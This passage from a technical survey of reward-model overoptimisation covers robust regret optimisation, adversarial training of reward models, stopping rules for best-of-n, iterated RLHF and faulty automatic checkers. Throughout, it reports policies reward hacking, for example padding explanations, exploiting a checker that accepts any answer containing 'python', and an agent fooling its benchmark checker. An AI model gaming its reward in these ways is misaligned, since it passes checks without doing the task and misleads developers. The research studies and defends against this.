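| A half the time, B half | **1** | 2 | 2.5 |
| A two thirds, B one third | 0.67 | **1.33** | 2.67 |

Maximising worst-case value splits the probability evenly between A and B, although A scores higher. Minimising worst-case regret also splits it, but puts more on A. In general, the regret-minimising policy gives each response other than the highest-scoring one a probability of $(\hat r_i-t)/\delta$ if its score exceeds a threshold $t$, and zero otherwise. The highest-scoring response gets the rest. Raising $\delta$ lowers the threshold, so more responses share the probability.

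Wang and colleagues prove that if the scores rank all responses correctly, the regret-minimising policy earns at least as much true reward as the value-maximising policy with the same $\delta$. But if the ranking is correct, always giving the top-scoring response would earn even more, and there would be no overoptimisation to prevent. The theorem does not show which policy protects better when the ranking is wrong.

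As $\delta$ grows, both robust policies approach an equal probability for every possible response, rather than the reference policy, and almost every possible text is nonsense. The total error over all those texts would be enormous, so setting $\delta$ literally would produce a policy close to that equal spread. The practical algorithm avoids this by working within groups of 16 sampled responses and rescaling $\delta$ to match. It adds a bonus to each response's score, with larger bonuses for responses that score highly but have a low probability within the group. The budget $\delta$ grows with the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, on the assumption that the reward model becomes less reliable further away.

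Wang and colleagues tested the method on a 0.5-billion-parameter policy. The proxy was a 184-million-parameter reward model that agreed with a separate gold reward model on 85.7% of comparisons. They compared the method with PPO and with GRPO, a similar algorithm that judges each response against others to the same prompt. The table gives the highest average gold reward during training, as a gain over the starting policy, and how far the run had gone by then. Each figure averages five runs.

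| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at the peak | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust regret, bonus shared among responses | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Robust regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Robust value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

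Robust regret had the highest peak, and robust value did much worse than no protection. Robust regret's advantage depends on the version used, because the simpler version stayed below both ordinary algorithms. The researchers tuned its settings with the gold model, including a search over 20 combinations for the winning version. A developer would need human ratings to tune the settings and to find the peak. Robust regret raised the peak, but like every other method, it could still get worse after drifting too far.

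The benefit also depends on the proxy. All the methods did about equally well with a larger proxy that agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of comparisons. Overoptimisation was more severe, and the methods differed more, when the proxy agreed on only 73.6%. Robust regret is therefore most useful when the proxy is informative but clearly flawed. A developer without a gold model needs another way to tell whether a proxy fits that description.

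### Attacking the reward model

The adversary can also be a real one. In *adversarial training*, developers search for responses that a reward model wrongly scores highly, then retrain the model to score them lower. The result is a better proxy, which any method of optimisation can use. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automate the search with a second reward model, $\hat r_2$, and a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack the first, $\hat r_1$. The attacking policy's reward is

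$$\hat r_1(x,y)-\lambda\,\hat r_2(x,y),$$

provided that $\hat r_1$ scores the response above the average for ordinary responses to the prompt. Otherwise the attacker gets a lower reward. The weight $\lambda$ is usually above 1, so the attacker looks for responses that the first model likes and the second strongly dislikes.

The researchers kept only attacks with an unusually large gap between the two models. They paired each with an ordinary response of above-average score and labelled the ordinary one as better, with no human involved. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original training data and trained a new reward model on the enlarged set. They then repeated the attack on the new model, and after two rounds it no longer succeeded.

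Before retraining, the attacks succeeded on all 128 prompts in a test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as a success if the proxy scored the response above average and the gold model scored it about two standard deviations below average. Simply overoptimising a policy against the proxy produced such a response about 1% of the time. The attacks also worked against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters, more than 80% of the time. These models gave high scores to text without punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle. With the retrained reward models, reinforcement learning could run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

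The experiments help explain why penalties for disagreement have had mixed results. The gap between the two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold score on ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 on the attacker's responses. Penalising every response therefore adds mostly noise near the start of training, whereas searching for extreme gaps finds bad responses.

A reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses does not measure this kind of protection. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares policies of 3 and 8 billion parameters trained against ordinary and adversarially trained reward models. The reward model with the most adversarial training fitted held-out data worse than the ordinary one, yet policies trained against it did better and tended to stay closer to their starting point.

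An attack can expose an error in a reward model only if the second reward model does not share it, so adversarial training, like ensembles, relies on a version of the assumption that the set contains the true reward. The automatic labels can also be wrong, since an unusual but excellent response would enter the data as a bad example if the second model underrated it. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested searching for responses on which a reward model and human annotators disagree, which could reveal errors common to all the models, but Bukharin and colleagues considered this too expensive.

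## Using new true-reward labels to stop or retrain

Even a few hundred new measurements of the true reward can help a developer decide how far to optimise, and with more the developer can retrain the reward model. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, the developer can also replace the reward model with a program that checks each answer, though such programs make mistakes too.

### Finding the peak from rated samples

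The geometric stopping rule assumes a limit on how wrong the proxy can be, but a calibration set makes it possible to measure the error instead. For best-of-n, one set of rated responses is enough to estimate the true reward at every $n$.

Let $u$ be a response's percentile by proxy score, from 0 to 1, and let $g(u)$ be the average true reward of responses at that percentile. The winner among $n$ responses has density $nu^{n-1}$, so its average true reward and the slope of that average are

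$$V(n)=\int_0^1 g(u)\,nu^{n-1}\,du,\qquad V'(n)=\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm, HedgeTune, that estimates the slope from rated responses and finds the $n$ at which it is zero. The developer does this once and uses the same $n$ for later prompts. In the paper's illustration, $g(u)$ is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, so quality rises up to the 92nd percentile and then drops sharply. The average true reward is then proportional to $n/\big((n+12)(n+13)\big)$, which is highest at $n=12$ and $n=13$. If the best response is worth 1, the average is 0.19 for a single sample, 0.68 at the peak and 0.27 at $n=100$.

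HedgeTune also works for two softer versions of best-of-n. *Soft best-of-n* draws $n$ responses and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\hat r}$, so $\lambda=0$ gives a random response and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n. At the best $\lambda$, the covariance between proxy and true reward among the drawn responses is zero on average. *Best-of-Poisson* draws a random number of responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. When proxy scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average proxy reward, so it closely approximates the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective without training.

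Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that $V(n)$ has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. This holds if $g(u)$ has at most one turning point, but not in general. Suppose responses have a true reward of 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and in the top 1%, and 0 elsewhere. The average true reward rises to 0.63 at $n=3$, falls to 0.29 at $n=25$, and then rises towards 1. A developer should look at the whole estimated curve before relying on a point where the slope is zero.

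In one experiment, the researchers generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the proxy's ranking of the top 5%. They measured success by how often the chosen summary's true reward was at least 10% higher than a random one's. From about $n=50$, soft best-of-n with a tuned $\lambda$ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n. They also tested proxies trained on a gold reward model's preferences. With some of these, the gold reward fell from the start, so $n=1$ was best. With others, it fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large $n$.

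These tests used gold scores for 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, far more labels than people could supply. If a developer instead rates $M$ random responses and reweights them to imitate best-of-n, a rough calculation suggests the estimate is about as precise as one from $M(2n-1)/n^2$ ratings of actual best-of-n winners. With 200 ratings, that is about 32 winners at $n=12$ but only 4 at $n=100$. A few hundred random ratings can therefore roughly locate a peak at small $n$, but not one at large $n$. The developer would get more from the same number of ratings by mostly rating responses that the proxy ranks highly and adjusting the weights to match.

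### Tuning a pool of models

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends the idea from tuning one setting to tuning several. One model writes candidate answers, several models score them, and the method chooses among them by a weighted sum of the scores. Gradient ascent sets the weights to maximise the true reward on a calibration set. With a single reward model, a fixed weight on the reference policy and no negative weights, the method is essentially HedgeTune.

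A negative weight is useful when a proxy is less accurate than random guessing. In a test on multiple-choice science questions, the researchers paired a vision-language model with an artificial proxy whose accuracy they controlled. When the proxy was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, calibration gave it a negative weight, so its approval counted against an answer.

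They also tested the method on school mathematics problems with four small language models. They calibrated the weights on 200 problems and tested them on 1,119 others. The table gives accuracy averaged over sample sizes from 20 to 200, and the best-of-n column uses whichever scoring rule did best.

| Model writing the answers | Single answer | Best-of-n | Tuned pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
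| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Tuning added 1.4 to 3.4 points over best-of-n for the three weaker models and nothing for the strongest. When Gemma or Qwen2 wrote the answers, Phi-3.5's score got by far the largest weight, so much of the improvement over a single answer probably came from having a stronger model score a weaker model's answers. The labels also took unusually little work to produce, because an answer key for 200 problems is enough to grade 200 responses to each, or 40,000 in all.

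### Noise in the stopping point

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured true reward also selects on noisy estimates, so the optimiser's curse applies. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and a developer estimates each one's win rate from 256 separate comparisons. Each estimate has a standard error of about 3 points, and the highest estimate exceeds the true win rate by 4.8 points on average. Rating the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts gives an estimate without this selection bias.

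Stopping slightly too early or too late often loses little reward, because the curve is flat near its peak. In the illustration from Khalaf and colleagues, stopping at $n=8$ or $n=20$ loses about 5% of the peak reward. The loss can be much larger on other curves. In the traffic simulation of Laidlaw and colleagues, a penalty that was somewhat too light led to a collapse. When the measurements are too noisy to tell two stopping points apart, the earlier one is usually safer.

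### Labelling new outputs and retraining

Stopping optimisation leaves the reward model's errors in place. In *iterated feedback*, the developer optimises a policy, asks people to compare its new outputs, retrains the reward model on their answers and optimises again. If the policy has found a trick that the reward model overrates, the new comparisons include examples of it, so retraining can correct the error.

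*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts the benefit from its fitted law for reinforcement learning, $d(a-b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$. Adding their gains gives

$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(a-b\log\frac dk\Big)=d\,(a-b\log d)+b\,d\log k.$$

Splitting the optimisation into $k$ rounds therefore adds $b\,d\log k$ to the true reward. With the earlier example values, $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the true reward from one round peaks at 1.79, at 20 nats, and four rounds covering the same total distance reach 4.28.

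The derivation makes two assumptions:

- The coefficients $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round.
- The distances $d$ add up across rounds.

Gao and colleagues warn that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds. If $d$ is fixed, the predicted reward grows without limit as $k$ rises, because the law has an infinite slope at zero distance, where it is known to be wrong. The formula also implies that ten rounds, each run to its own peak, would gain ten times as much as one, which cannot continue once the policy has little left to improve.

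In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, small reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, collecting preferences on about 1,000 prompts per round. After one round, the gold reward fell below zero when the policy moved beyond about 200 nats. After four rounds it stayed positive if each round restarted from the reference policy, even when the reward model learned only from the latest comparisons, so fresh data helped without a larger training set. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

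These results support the prediction that more rounds help, but the best procedure does not fit either assumption. The reward model improved from round to round, so the coefficients probably changed, and the policy restarted from the reference each time, so the distances did not accumulate. Continuing from the previous policy is closer to what the formula describes, but it did worst. Those policies could not recover from early overoptimisation, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy did better, but the most overoptimised runs still did not recover.

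Retraining on new comparisons cannot correct a bias that the labellers share, and it can also take several rounds to correct other errors. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tracks a bias that was already in the preference data. In each round, GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts, and the researchers added the rankings to the earlier data. The bias grew as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and very little in the fifth. Suppressing the bias also reduced the improvement in the policy's win rate.

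### What automatic checkers miss

An automatic checker's reward can be wrong wherever the checker doesn't test what the developer wants, even though the reward isn't learned from a limited set of human preference comparisons.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers. Programs that compare answers with a key err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were equivalent to the key but written differently. Unit tests more often err by accepting incorrect work. A determined attacker found incorrect solutions that passed the tests for 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Even formal proof checking can miss errors, because the software verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, not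 that the statement expresses the intended problem.

The effect on training depends on whether the errors are random. Let the true reward $R$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the checker accepts wrong answers with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects correct ones with probability $\rho^-$, the average recorded reward is

$$\rho^+ +(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,R.$$

Methods that compare responses to the same prompt cancel the constant $\rho^+$, so the errors only weaken the signal as long as the bracketed factor is positive. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a factor of 0.90. A language-model judge had error rates of 16.2% and 33.6%, which gives a factor of 0.50. In one experiment covered by the survey, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% accuracy,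 compared with 75.9% without flips. Another model, however, collapsed when 30% were flipped.

Errors that the policy can trigger are far more dangerous. When researchers made a checker accept any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. Developers who drop the KL term because their reward comes from a rule rely on that rule having no such weakness.

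In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this with a true reward that a program could calculate exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten facts, such as the user's role and the tool involved, and a 4-billion-parameter model explains the decision by citing the facts behind it. The facts have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can work out which facts mattered. The researchers trained the model against several incomplete checkers, starting from a true reward of 0.73.

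| What the checker tests | How often it prefers the worse of two explanations | Final checker score | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant facts and no others | 0% | same as true reward | 0.87 |
| Whether the cited facts settle the decision | 21% | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Whether the relevant facts are included | 13% | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Whether the decision is right | 50% | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Neither of the checkers in the middle rows penalises irrelevant facts, so the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three were enough. The checker in the last row soon gave every explanation full marks. Because the scores were identical, the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. That checker ranked explanations no better than chance, yet it did less damage than the two that rewarded padding. Measuring the checkers' errors before training, along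 with a short pilot run, predicted the kind of failure, but the amount of damage varied between replications.

A checker can also be wrong often without making the policy measurably worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a newer set of about 105 per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the two trained models differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75. The optimism gap was therefore large, but the regret was too small to detect. When Zhang audited programs that appeared to have been wrongly rewarded, about half were really wrong. The rate of false passes hardly changed during training, which suggests that the model kept making its existing mistakes rather than learning to exploit the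 tests. A gap in one task's tests rewards only particular wrong programs, unlike padding, which works on every prompt. The result comes from small models and short training runs, and a more capable model might find tricks that these did not.

Developers can look for such weaknesses before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the newer ones. The counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false passes that training later rewarded. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends attacking a checker with automatically generated inputs before using it as a reward. But some faults appear only once a policy starts to optimise. *Gaia2* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent learned to fool the automatic checker during reinforcement learning, and that the developers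 had to add another test to stop it.

Using the true reward on some training steps also helps, but those steps may have to be frequent. Gupta and Joshi describe controlled arithmetic experiments in which a perfect checker was needed on only every tenth step if the faulty checker would merely have stalled progress. When the faulty checker would have caused a collapse, the perfect one was needed on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the text that triggered the false reward.
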